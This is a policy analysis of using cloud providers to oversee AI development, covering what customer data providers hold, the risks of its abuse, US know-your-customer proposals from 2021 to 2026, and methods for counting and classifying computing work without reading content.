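# Cloud providers as points of AI oversight: the risk of data abuse and the limits on investigating misuse

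## What a cloud provider can see, and what oversight would ask of it

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and hosted software over the internet. Customers who work with AI use them in two main ways. An infrastructure service supplies machines, often with specialised AI chips, on which customers run their own software. A model platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, supplies AI models that the provider hosts. The customer sends a prompt and gets an answer back without managing the machine.

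Much of the world's AI work passes through a handful of cloud providers, so governments and researchers have come to see them as a good place to monitor it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea at length, proposing that providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. Proposals differ widely in how closely providers would monitor customers. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a white paper from Microsoft, one of the largest providers, calls for wider know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify who a customer is and who controls it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also wants a legal duty to report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes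 using bills and allocation logs to audit how much computing each customer received. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes furthest, proposing that providers log all access and usage under identified names and open those logs to inspectors.

Using cloud providers for oversight raises two questions: whether providers, or the governments behind them, would misuse what they learn about customers, and how far an investigator can follow an attack that passes through a cloud. It is hard to reduce the risk of misuse without limiting investigations, or to help investigators without increasing that risk. An investigator can read a stored prompt to learn what an attacker asked for, but a curious employee can also read one to learn what a customer is about to launch. Deleting the prompt protects the customer and ends that line of inquiry. Some records, though, help investigators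 a lot and expose customers only a little, so it matters exactly which data a provider holds.

### Why AI work gathers in a few clouds, and what stays outside

Developers rent computing power from cloud providers mainly because of cost. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations (the reporting threshold in a since-revoked US executive order) would occupy around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Few developers can buy that much hardware up front, let alone house, power and network it, but a cloud provider can, and it spreads the expense over many customers.

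Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip ownership, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share includes chips that Google and Meta keep for themselves, so it overstates what an outsider could rent from the five. But Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these companies. The hardware is also geographically concentrated. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins's *Compute North vs. Compute South* took a census of six large providers in October 2023 and found that eight of the nine cloud regions offering the H100, then the strongest chip for training, were in the United States.

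Oversight through cloud providers would still miss a lot of AI development, because some developers own their machines. Meta trained its early Llama models on private clusters, and Google DeepMind presumably works mostly on its parent's chips. In such cases the provider and the customer are the same firm, which Heim and colleagues say creates unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. More labs may buy their own chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026. Private clusters are also harder to notice. One expert told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that any export-restricted chips smuggled into China were probably running in private clusters, since a public cloud that openly offered them would endanger its other business with Nvidia.

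Downloadable models are a bigger gap in oversight. Anyone with a good enough computer can run one at home, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that no platform is present there to log anything. Even in data centers, a scheme that watched only the famous labs would miss a lot of AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced of these labs together probably used under half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

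### Four layers, seen through one customer

A hypothetical six-person start-up sells a tool that finds security flaws in other companies' code. It rents 64 AI chips from a cloud provider for 30 days to adapt a downloadable model to the job, and it sends the hardest cases to a larger model on the provider's platform. The provider can learn about the start-up from four layers of information: identity and payment; the quantity of computing and network metadata; hardware measurements; and content. The first three are metadata, meaning records about use.

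The start-up must give identity and payment details to open an account. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of six providers, large and small, and interviewed people at commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers typically collect names, billing addresses, card or bank details, tax identifiers, internet addresses, device types, times of access and sometimes cookies describing sites the user visited earlier. From these, the provider knows who pays for the start-up's account and roughly where its staff are. It may not know who owns the start-up, since a shell company can have a valid card and customers can fake much of the other information. Finding the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls a customer, requires a separate inquiry like those banks make for risky clients.

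Resellers weaken this layer further. If the start-up buys its computing through a reseller, the provider's contract and invoices name the reseller, and the start-up's details are in the reseller's files, perhaps in another country. The start-up's users are hidden from the provider in a similar way, because they reach the hosted model through the start-up's account. If one of them is a criminal probing stolen code, the provider sees only the start-up.

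The quantity of computing is much harder to fake, because the provider measures it. Providers commonly bill AI computing by the chip-hour, with separate charges for storage and network use, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes. The start-up's month comes to 46,080 chip-hours, while the 60,000-chip run above would come to about 130 million. So the provider can rule out, without opening any files, that the start-up trained a frontier model on this account, though the start-up could have accounts elsewhere. Network metadata shows which outside addresses the machines exchanged data with, when, and how much. Investigators often want this information first after an intrusion. The same records would be useful to a competitor because they show the start-up's growth week by week.

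Hardware measurements reveal more about the work itself. Providers routinely measure power draw and traffic between machines to keep equipment healthy, and some also record how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are. For the start-up, these readings would show 64 chips running at a steady load for weeks and constantly exchanging data, a pattern that suggests training. They would not show what the model was learning. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or a financial model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A customer can also disguise the pattern, usually by running less efficiently and paying more.

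Content is what customers store or send: files, code, prompts and model outputs. The difference between the two services matters most here. On the rented machines, the start-up's code and training data are normally off limits to the provider. Heim and colleagues report that providers promise not to look without permission, except where they must to keep the system running or where the law compels them. Internal audits back this promise, but it is not a physical barrier. On most rented machines, the provider's own management software runs underneath the customer's. The customer controls all the software only on bare-metal machines, and even there the provider runs the network.

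On a model platform, the provider's systems must process a prompt to answer it, but the provider's policy determines how long they keep it. Citing vendor documents from May 2026, Ansari reports that OpenAI kept its logs for abuse monitoring (checking prompts and outputs for violations of a service's rules) for 30 days by default, and that Google's cloud had a 90-day standard tier. OpenAI also offered zero data retention, under which it does not keep prompts and outputs after answering. When a platform hosts another company's model, both companies' rules apply. For example, Google checks pictures sent to Anthropic's models for suspected child-abuse images, in addition to Anthropic's own filters.

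If the provider reads the start-up's prompts, it finds vulnerable code and requests to show how an intruder would exploit it. An intruder would send the same prompts, so their content can't show whether the work is legitimate, but the identity layer might. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, suggest combining layers for this reason. A suspicious prompt together with a jump in computing use could justify a look at the raw logs, unless the activity fits the legitimate purpose of a verified customer. Their suggestion concerns model platforms. For rented hardware, they think content monitoring might have to wait for advances in confidential computing, which runs software in memory that the machine's operator isn't meant to be able to read. Even then, they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally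 or commercially viable.

The legal doubt has some merit. Advocates of cloud oversight rely heavily on a comparison with banks, which already report on their customers. The comparison fits the identity and quantity layers fairly well. But Ansari argues that checking individual queries is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that nobody has settled whether existing privacy law allows it at the level of detail enforcement would need.

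### What encryption hides

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Providers advertise it widely, and it protects customers against many threats, but often not against the provider itself.

Encryption at rest protects stored files, so a thief who steals a disk holding the start-up's training data cannot read it. Whether the provider can read the data depends on who controls the key. Some services let customers manage their own keys, which narrows the provider's access, but a hosted service still needs to decrypt the data whenever it works on it.

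Encryption in transit protects data only while it is moving, so whether the provider can read the traffic depends on where it is decrypted. When an engineer at the start-up connects securely to a rented machine, the start-up's own software decrypts the data, and the provider's network carries traffic with visible addresses but unreadable contents. When the start-up calls the hosted model, the platform decrypts the data because the model needs readable text.

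Data can still be exposed during computation, because a processor ordinarily works on readable data in memory, which someone with enough control over the machine could copy. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by keeping data encrypted while it is in use. The hardware is already on the market, but Ansari found that, as of May 2026, none of the four large vendors in the study offered confidential computing through the interface customers use to call hosted models.

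No form of encryption hides the start-up's name, payments or chip-hours, because the provider needs these to send a bill. The provider can also still take most hardware measurements, since a power meter works the same whatever the chip is calculating. If a customer's work were fully encrypted, an investigator could still see who held the account, when they used the service and how much they used, but would lack direct evidence of what they did.

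### Five kinds of abuse

"Data abuse" covers several different wrongs, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

A provider could use what it knows commercially against its customers. If it sold its own security tool, for example, it could learn from the start-up's bills how fast the rival product is growing and which hosted model the start-up relies on, all without seeing content. The largest providers have an incentive to do this because they build AI products themselves or invest in the labs that do. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024. An incentive is not evidence of misuse, but limiting oversight to metadata would do little to reduce this risk.

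A less obvious problem is that providers could reuse data collected for oversight. A start-up might hand over a founder's passport for a safety check, and the scan might later be used in a sales database or a credit score. Heim and colleagues found that providers already use customer records for marketing and pass some to outside vendors for promotion. New identity rules would add more sensitive documents to those records, so any rule about what providers must collect needs another about what else they may do with it.

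Some employees also look at data they shouldn't, out of curiosity, for money or on behalf of someone else. Logging staff access deters this and helps to catch it afterwards. Vendors evidently believe that customers worry about it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites an IBM post that lists limits on employees' access to customer data among the benefits of a "sovereign" cloud, which is built to keep data under the control of a chosen country or customer. The post is sales material, so it isn't evidence of how often such abuse happens.

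Disclosure to governments is harder to classify, because investigations need some of it. If one of the start-up's users breaks into a hospital, the police will want the records, and a warrant or subpoena can compel the provider to hand them over. Disclosure becomes abuse when a state takes more than the case calls for, or uses records gathered for AI safety for espionage or political control. Heim and colleagues think states would have strong incentives to do so. They point to China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges citizens and companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and to US surveillance orders in 2022 that required Microsoft to give access to at least 42,000 accounts. That figure shows that governments compel disclosure on a large scale, but not how many of the demands were excessive. Confidential computing would prevent a provider from disclosing content to governments,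 because the provider couldn't read it, but this would also keep the content from the police investigating the hospital case.

Finally, selective enforcement requires hardly any data. A provider can switch off any account, and could do so to a rival, a dissident or a foreign firm for conduct that it tolerates in others. Published rules and a right of appeal would help against this, but better encryption would not. Heim and colleagues want an appeal process in any scheme that gives providers powers of enforcement. Ansari notes that a platform can currently impose controls that the business using it can neither adjust nor contest. The start-up is vulnerable because its ordinary prompts look like an attacker's, and a mistaken suspension would take its product offline the same day.

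## Customer identity checks: the US proposals since 2021

US proposals to identify cloud customers began as a response to hacking. On 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. The US Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an early notice inviting comment, describes the order's aim as deterring foreign hackers from using American infrastructure services. According to the law firm DWT, providers would have to verify the identity of foreigners who opened or held accounts. Providers would keep a file on each foreign customer rather than report to the government, and investigators could ask for the file after an attack. Commerce could also bar providers and their resellers from serving foreign people or places associated with hacking.

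The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules. LexBlog, which publishes legal commentary, warned that the order's definition of an infrastructure service might cover other technology companies, and that the incoming Biden administration might want more time. Commerce published its early notice in September 2021 and did not publish a full proposal until January 2024.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) applied the idea of customer identity checks to AI. Under its scheme, a provider would check customers according to how much computing they used, wherever they came from. It suggested an initial threshold of about the amount of computing OpenAI used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models had reached that threshold in 2023. Providers would track each customer's chip-hours, with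 warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks.

Under those checks, a company would provide its proof of incorporation, its tax number and the names of its directors and board members. Senior staff and beneficial owners would give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity-document numbers. The customer would describe in general terms how it planned to use the computing power, and the provider would look into anyone to whom the customer sublet that power.

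If a customer matched a government list of high-risk traits, the provider would then report it to a new unit in the Commerce Department. Egan and Heim suggest traits that include being on a sanctions list, having unclear funding, having a board with strong ties to a country of concern, and requesting far more computing than leading models need. Most of these describe who the customer is, so a provider could report a company that had done nothing wrong.

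Egan and Heim accept that their threshold would miss smaller models that can help with cyberattacks or biochemical weapons. It would also miss hackers who rent a single cheap server, the original target of Order 13984. They propose combining the two schemes, with light checks on all infrastructure customers and full checks on those near the frontier.

### The 2024 rule: a file on every foreign customer

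The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have combined identity checks on foreign customers of every size with reports on foreigners who trained certain large AI models.

The rule covered any American company offering an infrastructure service, including free trials and bare-metal machines. It defined such a service by whether customers could install software they chose. The start-up's 64 rented chips would therefore have counted, but its calls to a hosted model apparently would not.

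The proposed rule would have required each provider to have a written customer identification program. The provider would have had to ask every customer whether it or any of its beneficial owners was foreign. If all of them were American, the rule would have required no further identity checks. A beneficial owner was anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25% of it. If a Canadian living in Toronto owned 30% of an American start-up, for example, the provider would have had to collect and verify that owner's details before opening the account.

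For foreign customers and owners, the minimum file contained:

- name, address and the places from which they would use the service;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
- email address and telephone number;
- the internet address, date and time of each occasion on which they accessed or administered the account.

Unlike the other items, the last would grow for as long as the account stayed open. An investigator could use it to connect a customer to an intrusion at a particular minute. It would also show when a company's staff worked and where they travelled.

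Providers could verify identities through documents, other methods or both. They would also have to decide in advance whether to refuse, restrict, monitor more closely or close an account when verification failed. They would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

Most of this information would have stayed with the provider. Commerce would have received an annual certification describing how the program worked, how many customers the provider had, where its foreign beneficial owners were and how many foreign accounts remained unverified. One stated purpose of the rule was to make it easier for law enforcement to request the underlying records. This arrangement would have limited routine disclosure to the government but left the provider with a large collection of files it might never otherwise have assembled.

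The proposed rule would have required foreign resellers to run equivalent programs. A provider that learned a reseller was not complying would have had to act, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem. DWT points out that the government had no direct way to enforce the rule against foreign resellers, so American providers would have had to police them. This would have closed part of the gap that resellers create, although an American provider could have judged a foreign reseller's honesty only from a distance.

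Commerce could also exempt a provider from the identification program if the provider ran a good enough scheme for detecting and responding to "red flags" of abuse, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. Commerce would consider whether the provider voluntarily gave law enforcement forensic information and whether it joined an industry group for sharing data in privacy-preserving ways. The exemption would thus let providers keep fewer identity files in return for monitoring customers' behaviour more. It also gave them a commercial reason to help investigators, which made their cooperation somewhat less voluntary.

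### Reports on foreign training and the power to restrict customers

The AI part of the rule came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. A provider would have had to tell Commerce when it knew that a transaction with a foreign person could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The listed capabilities included finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets, generating disinformation and tricking people into giving up access.

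A company could have knowledge under the rule without being certain. In one of the rule's examples, an American cloud company invests in a foreign firm, partly in the form of computing credits, and must report if it has reason to believe that the firm will use them to train such a model. In another, an American company trains a model for a foreign client and must report once adjustments made partway through give it reason to believe that the model will cross the threshold.

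The provider would have 15 days to file a report naming the customer and its ultimate owner. The report would also include payment details, internet addresses, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would have to explain how the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) would be protected, and list any security incidents in the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code. A foreign reseller would report to its American provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Commerce could then ask for more information about anything that raised a national security concern.

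These reports would have posed a greater risk of government misuse than the identity files. Providers would have handed over identity files when investigators asked for them, but would have sent training reports to the government automatically, without any suspicion of wrongdoing by the customer. A report on a foreign AI company's training run would have disclosed the size and timetable of an unreleased project to a government that might favour the company's American competitors.

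It is hard to say how many companies this would have affected, because Commerce left the technical conditions to later interpretive rules. The definition of training was very broad, covering any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. If the start-up had been Canadian, its work adapting a downloadable model to find security flaws would have counted as training for a listed capability. Whether the provider had to report it would have depended on the technical conditions Commerce had not yet set. DWT reports that Commerce asked for comments on the definition and on which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreigner was training a model.

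Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could also impose "special measures" on customers, banning their accounts or attaching conditions to them. These measures could target a foreign person with a pattern of using American infrastructure for cyberattacks or supplying it to attackers, or a whole foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people did so.

To use the power, the Secretary had to consult other departments, weigh the effect on legitimate business and publish a written, unclassified determination. Congress had to be notified of a measure within ten days, and the measure lapsed after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. But a ban on a jurisdiction would have penalised honest customers there for other people's conduct. The text also gave providers 30 days to petition against a civil fine, but it included no comparable procedure for customers who lost an account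 under a special measure. The power would have done little to stop an attack in progress, because providers had at least 180 days to comply and an attacker could move elsewhere within hours.

Providers could face civil fines of up to $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of $1 million or, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

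### A stalled rule and Microsoft's new proposal

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, the date of a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby. The Department of Commerce had not finished the rule when President Trump returned to office and revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

The revocation removed the order behind two parts of the proposal, the training reports and the requirement that foreign resellers verify their users. The identification program and the special measures still had a basis in Trump's own order of 2021, so the US Department of Commerce could have gone ahead with a narrower rule. It seems not to have done so. A copy of the department's text collected in March 2025 by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, was still labeled "proposed". In December 2026 Brad Smith of Microsoft was again asking the government to make cloud providers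 vet customers. According to a Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Microsoft head urges Congress to mandate US AI safety testing laws*, such a mandate would add a new layer to US controls if the government adopted it. So the general duty first planned in 2021 was evidently still not in force, although in November 2026 the government had issued a separate export rule on renting advanced chips abroad.

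Smith's request accompanied the white paper *AI Safety Can't Wait*, in which Microsoft proposes checks on customers who obtain "frontier-scale" computing and on those who get elevated access to high-risk AI capabilities. The second check would extend the idea beyond rented machines. According to Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, one of the paper's five steps would require cloud providers to know the customers who are accessing AI models. With its 64 chips, the start-up could avoid the first check and still be subject to the second if it wanted a hosted model with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks.

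Under Microsoft's proposal, providers would verify who a customer was and who ultimately controlled its access, then monitor for signs of a stolen account, evasion or serious misuse. KBY Technologies' news summary, *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*, says the checks would also cover intermediaries and that Microsoft already applies checks in proportion to risk on its Foundry platform. Microsoft wants governments to agree on minimum standards for verification, monitoring and record-keeping, including shared triggers for closer scrutiny, so that bad actors cannot simply choose the country with the weakest rules. Smith would have providers flag suspicious activity, but the paper's executive summary doesn't specify a numerical threshold or which agency would receive the reports, choices that would largely determine how intrusive the scheme became.

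The News International reports that Smith also sees the checks as extra protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download. This makes sense for the largest models. Nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied it, but running or adapting a very large one usually takes rented chips, and the company renting them out can ask who the customer is.

Microsoft wants a law in the first half of 2027. That looks unlikely because, according to press reports cited by KBY Technologies, the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto even a bipartisan bill.

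### How far the comparison with banks holds

Egan and Heim, like Microsoft, take banking as their model. American banks must identify customers and their beneficial owners, examine high-risk customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau.

The banking model is expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The federal budget for 2024 allotted $229 million to FinCEN, the bureau that receives the industry's reports, so the industry's US spending was nearly 180 times the bureau's budget. These figures cover much more than suspicious-activity reports, and they don't measure results. To judge whether cloud providers should copy the system, one would also want to know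 what share of the reports helps investigators, which Egan and Heim don't give in their account of banking.

When attackers are rare, even an accurate monitoring system can flag mostly innocent customers. If a hypothetical provider had a million foreign customers, of whom 100 were attackers, a system that caught 90% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce 90 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones. Each false report would put an innocent customer's details in a government file. Egan and Heim's scheme largely avoids this problem because it covers so few customers that officials could examine each one individually. The 2024 identification program also avoided large numbers of reports by leaving the files with providers. A broad duty to flag suspicious behaviour, which Smith seems to favour, would be the most exposed to the problem.

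Banks are also better placed than cloud providers to report misuse, because money laundering consists of financial transactions, which banks record in their own ledgers. A cloud provider's bills record how many chip-hours a customer used, but not whether the customer was defending a network or attacking one.

The history of bank reporting suggests that a reporting duty achieves little without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then produced a sharp rise in reports. It also led customers to get better at avoiding them. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, so people split large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could likewise divide a project among several accounts or providers.

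Structuring is probably harder with computing than with cash, because developers want large clusters of closely connected chips, and Egan and Heim note that orders that large usually involve negotiations with a sales team. To catch a customer who splits the work, providers would have to compare records. Antitrust law may restrict this among competitors, although US agencies have said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists to each other.

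After half a century, officials are still adjusting which financial firms the system covers. FinCEN's *Delaying the Effective Date of the Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism*, a January 2026 rule, postponed reporting requirements for investment advisers. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) proposed identity checks at companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value.

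Banks sometimes drop whole groups of customers because checking them costs more than they bring in, a practice known in the industry as de-risking. Cloud providers would have the same incentive. Under the 2024 rule, a foreign student renting a small server might have brought in a few dollars a month and exposed the provider to a fine of up to $250,000. Providers could have complied cheaply by refusing customers from certain countries, even without an order from the Secretary. Requiring checks only above a high computing threshold mostly prevents this, since a customer worth tens of millions of dollars is worth the time to vet.

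### Privacy, false identities and small providers

Privacy law is a particular problem for a scheme aimed at foreigners, because many of them live under data-protection laws, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, that limit what companies may collect and hand to foreign authorities. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have to keep the records from third parties unless access was lawful or consistent with the rule. That would not help a provider if US law required it to disclose records that European law required it to withhold. Microsoft's proposed common international minimum could reduce such conflicts, but only if it settled who may see the records as well as what providers must collect.

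The new files would also be valuable to thieves and tempting to a provider's own sales staff. The US Department of Commerce proposed some sensible protections. Providers would have had to deny access to employees without a need to know, and could have stored a description of an identity document instead of a copy, leaving no passport scans to lose. But the rule didn't require providers to store descriptions instead of copies, and it didn't explicitly ban using the files for marketing or competition, although such a ban would not have hindered investigators.

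Criminals can still hide behind shell companies, and attackers can take over accounts that have already been verified. Egan and Heim expect serious actors to keep disguising themselves, and suggest that officials carry out their own investigations and spot checks, which is feasible when only a few customers exceed the threshold. Microsoft's approach is to keep monitoring customers after the initial check. This is more promising against stolen accounts, but it requires providers to monitor honest customers too. Identity checks are probably best at stopping careless offenders and making the others spend time and money to evade them. Even customers who give a false identity can leave a payment record or an internet address for investigators to trace.

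Endicott (2026) argues in *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire* that Microsoft's push for rules looks like an attempt to keep smaller rivals from catching up. The worry is reasonable, since a compliance department costs a small provider a larger share of its revenue. According to KBY Technologies, Smith replies that the rules should not burden smaller companies or open-weight models below the frontier, and that large providers should share their checking tools. Sharing would save money, but a small provider that relied on Microsoft's tools would depend on a competitor to tell it which customers to trust. The 2024 proposal offered a more neutral version, in which an industry group would supply tools and expertise to smaller providers.

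American providers as a whole could also lose business. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acts alone, customers who value privacy may switch to providers in countries with looser rules, where American investigators could not get their records as easily. They see this as a reason to set a high threshold and to involve other countries.

Egan and Heim's main reply on privacy is that the checks need never touch content. The threshold depends only on chip-hours, and large customers already give ownership details to their banks. The reply is convincing for code, data and prompts, but not for commercial misuse, which doesn't require access to content. Without that access, the provider also has little means of checking what the customer says the computing is for. Egan and Heim concede that such statements are hard to verify, and suggest looking instead at the type of cluster, the connections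 between chips and the hours used.

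## Counting and classifying computing work without reading it

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues argue that a provider could check some of a customer's claims about its work without opening any files. The provider could use metadata, most of which it already holds, to work out how much computing a job used and whether the job was training a large AI model or running a finished one (inference).

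The four roles that they propose for providers need different data.

| Role | What the provider does | Data it needs | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects customers' models and data from theft | Surveillance of buildings, and controls on access to machines and networks | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against state-backed ones |
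| Record keeper | Stores who used how much computing, and when | Account details, bills, chip-hours | Already common practice |
| Verifier | Checks what customers declare | Identity documents, chip-hours, power and network readings; content for finer questions | Likely feasible for identity, quantity and broad type of work; otherwise impossible without seeing content |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access | A finding of its own, or an order or tip from the authorities | Easy for a whole account; impossible for a single model without seeing code or data |

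A record keeper stores data that its billing system already produces and hands it over when the law requires. A verifier has to ask customers what they plan to run and check their answers against measurements. Heim and colleagues would limit verification to customers with enough hardware for frontier AI, and think spot checks may be enough for less risky work. They also want to keep enforcement separate from verification. A provider might have to cut off a customer because of police intelligence about activity that its own measurements didn't detect, while a violation it did detect might call for a milder response, such as stopping one job.

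Heim and colleagues say it would be unacceptable to verify customers' work by giving providers direct access to code and data. They want providers to state in their terms of service which measurements they collect and how they use them. They also suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For more detailed questions, such as which data a developer used for training, they suggest confidential computing, in which the hardware would prove that one fact and reveal nothing else to the provider or regulator. In 2024 nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use.

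### Counting the operations

The usual unit of computing is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives the formula that a provider would use for each customer:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

The peak comes from the chip's specification. Utilization is the share of the peak that the job achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

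Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is about what an Nvidia H100 can do in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. It runs them at 40% utilization for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 × 10,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If all of this computing went into training one model, the total would be about three times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Above that threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. The developer would have passed it after about 29 days, but the total would be less than a third of the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US order. Assuming the same type of chip and the same utilization, the six-person start-up with 64 chips would use about 6.6 × 10^22 operations in its month, or about 1/150 of the EU threshold.

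Independent counts would be useful because regulators rely on developers' own figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has set up a technical way to check those figures.

Utilization is less certain than the number of chips and hours, which the provider bills for. A provider may measure it, infer it from power use or assume a typical value. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. With the figures in the example above, about 32,500 chips would be enough. The gap comes partly from utilization and partly from the different peak speeds assumed. Near a legal threshold, a difference of this size could decide whether a developer has to report, so any rule would need to fix these assumptions in advance.

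The total is also only an upper limit for any one model. The 10,000 chips could have trained one large model or ten small ones, or been used half the time to answer users' questions. The count is therefore more useful for ruling out a large training run than for proving that one took place. Even at 100% utilization, which no real job achieves, the chips in the example would perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so the provider could rule out a 16-bit training run of 10^26 operations on this cluster.

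### Work spread over several providers

If the developer split the same job equally among four providers, each would count about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Each count would be correct but below the EU threshold, even though the total would be about three times the threshold.

Heim and colleagues think dividing work among providers to stay under a threshold would be hard at the frontier. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were just above today's largest models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers, and few companies have clusters that large. This is a reasonable argument for a high threshold, but it is weaker for the EU's, which the developer in the example could avoid by using four providers.

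Splitting a training run between clusters has also become easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes methods that let separate clusters train one model while communicating rarely. The machines that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Providers could look for regular exchanges of data with outside addresses, but according to the paper this will be difficult unless they share information. It is uncertain how often anyone would attempt such a split.

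Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, to catch customers who move a job from one provider to the next. A developer that used 10,000 chips for three weeks at each of four providers in turn would have a low total at each, but every provider would see it computing at a frontier rate. The rate would be less help if the developer rented 2,500 chips from each of the four at the same time.

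To catch that developer, someone has to add the counts together. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a platform for sharing information among providers, like those banks use against fraud. It also proposes that providers report each large customer's total twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, or to accredited auditors. The recipient could then add up the totals, but a 90-day run might be over before the report arrived. Both systems also depend on identity checks good enough to show that four accounts have the same owner. Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for noticing when one entity poses as several of its customers.

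Sharing totals would increase the risk of commercial abuse, because each provider would see in a common ledger how much computing a rival lab was buying from all the others. Heim and colleagues call for a privacy-preserving way to exchange the data, but they don't design one. Private set intersection could identify the customers that providers share. In principle, a cryptographic system could also add up each customer's usage across providers without revealing the individual figures, and raise an alert only when the total crossed the threshold. A regulator would then get most of the information it needs, while competitors would learn very little.

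### Telling training from other work

A count shows how much a customer computed but not what kind of work it was, which workload classification tries to identify. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to show the same steady pattern as the start-up's 64 chips, but on tens of thousands of chips and with little traffic to the outside internet. By contrast, a service that answers users' questions keeps receiving requests from outside, and its load rises and falls with demand.

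They suggest that each provider first list which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model. The provider would collect measurements from known jobs on those machines and use the measurements to build a classifier, a program that sorts new jobs into types. Customers would declare what they were doing, the classifier would check the declaration, and staff would look into doubtful cases. Training a model is legal and common, so a result of "training" would matter only if it contradicted the customer's declaration or revealed a run the customer should have reported.

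Evidence that computing work could be classified without reading it was thin in 2024. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95% accuracy on AI jobs covering ten model designs, using data from more than 3,000 jobs at MIT. But researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and commercial clouds are more varied. Even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found no systematic tests against customers who tried to hide their work, and no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Three experiments later that year began to provide both.

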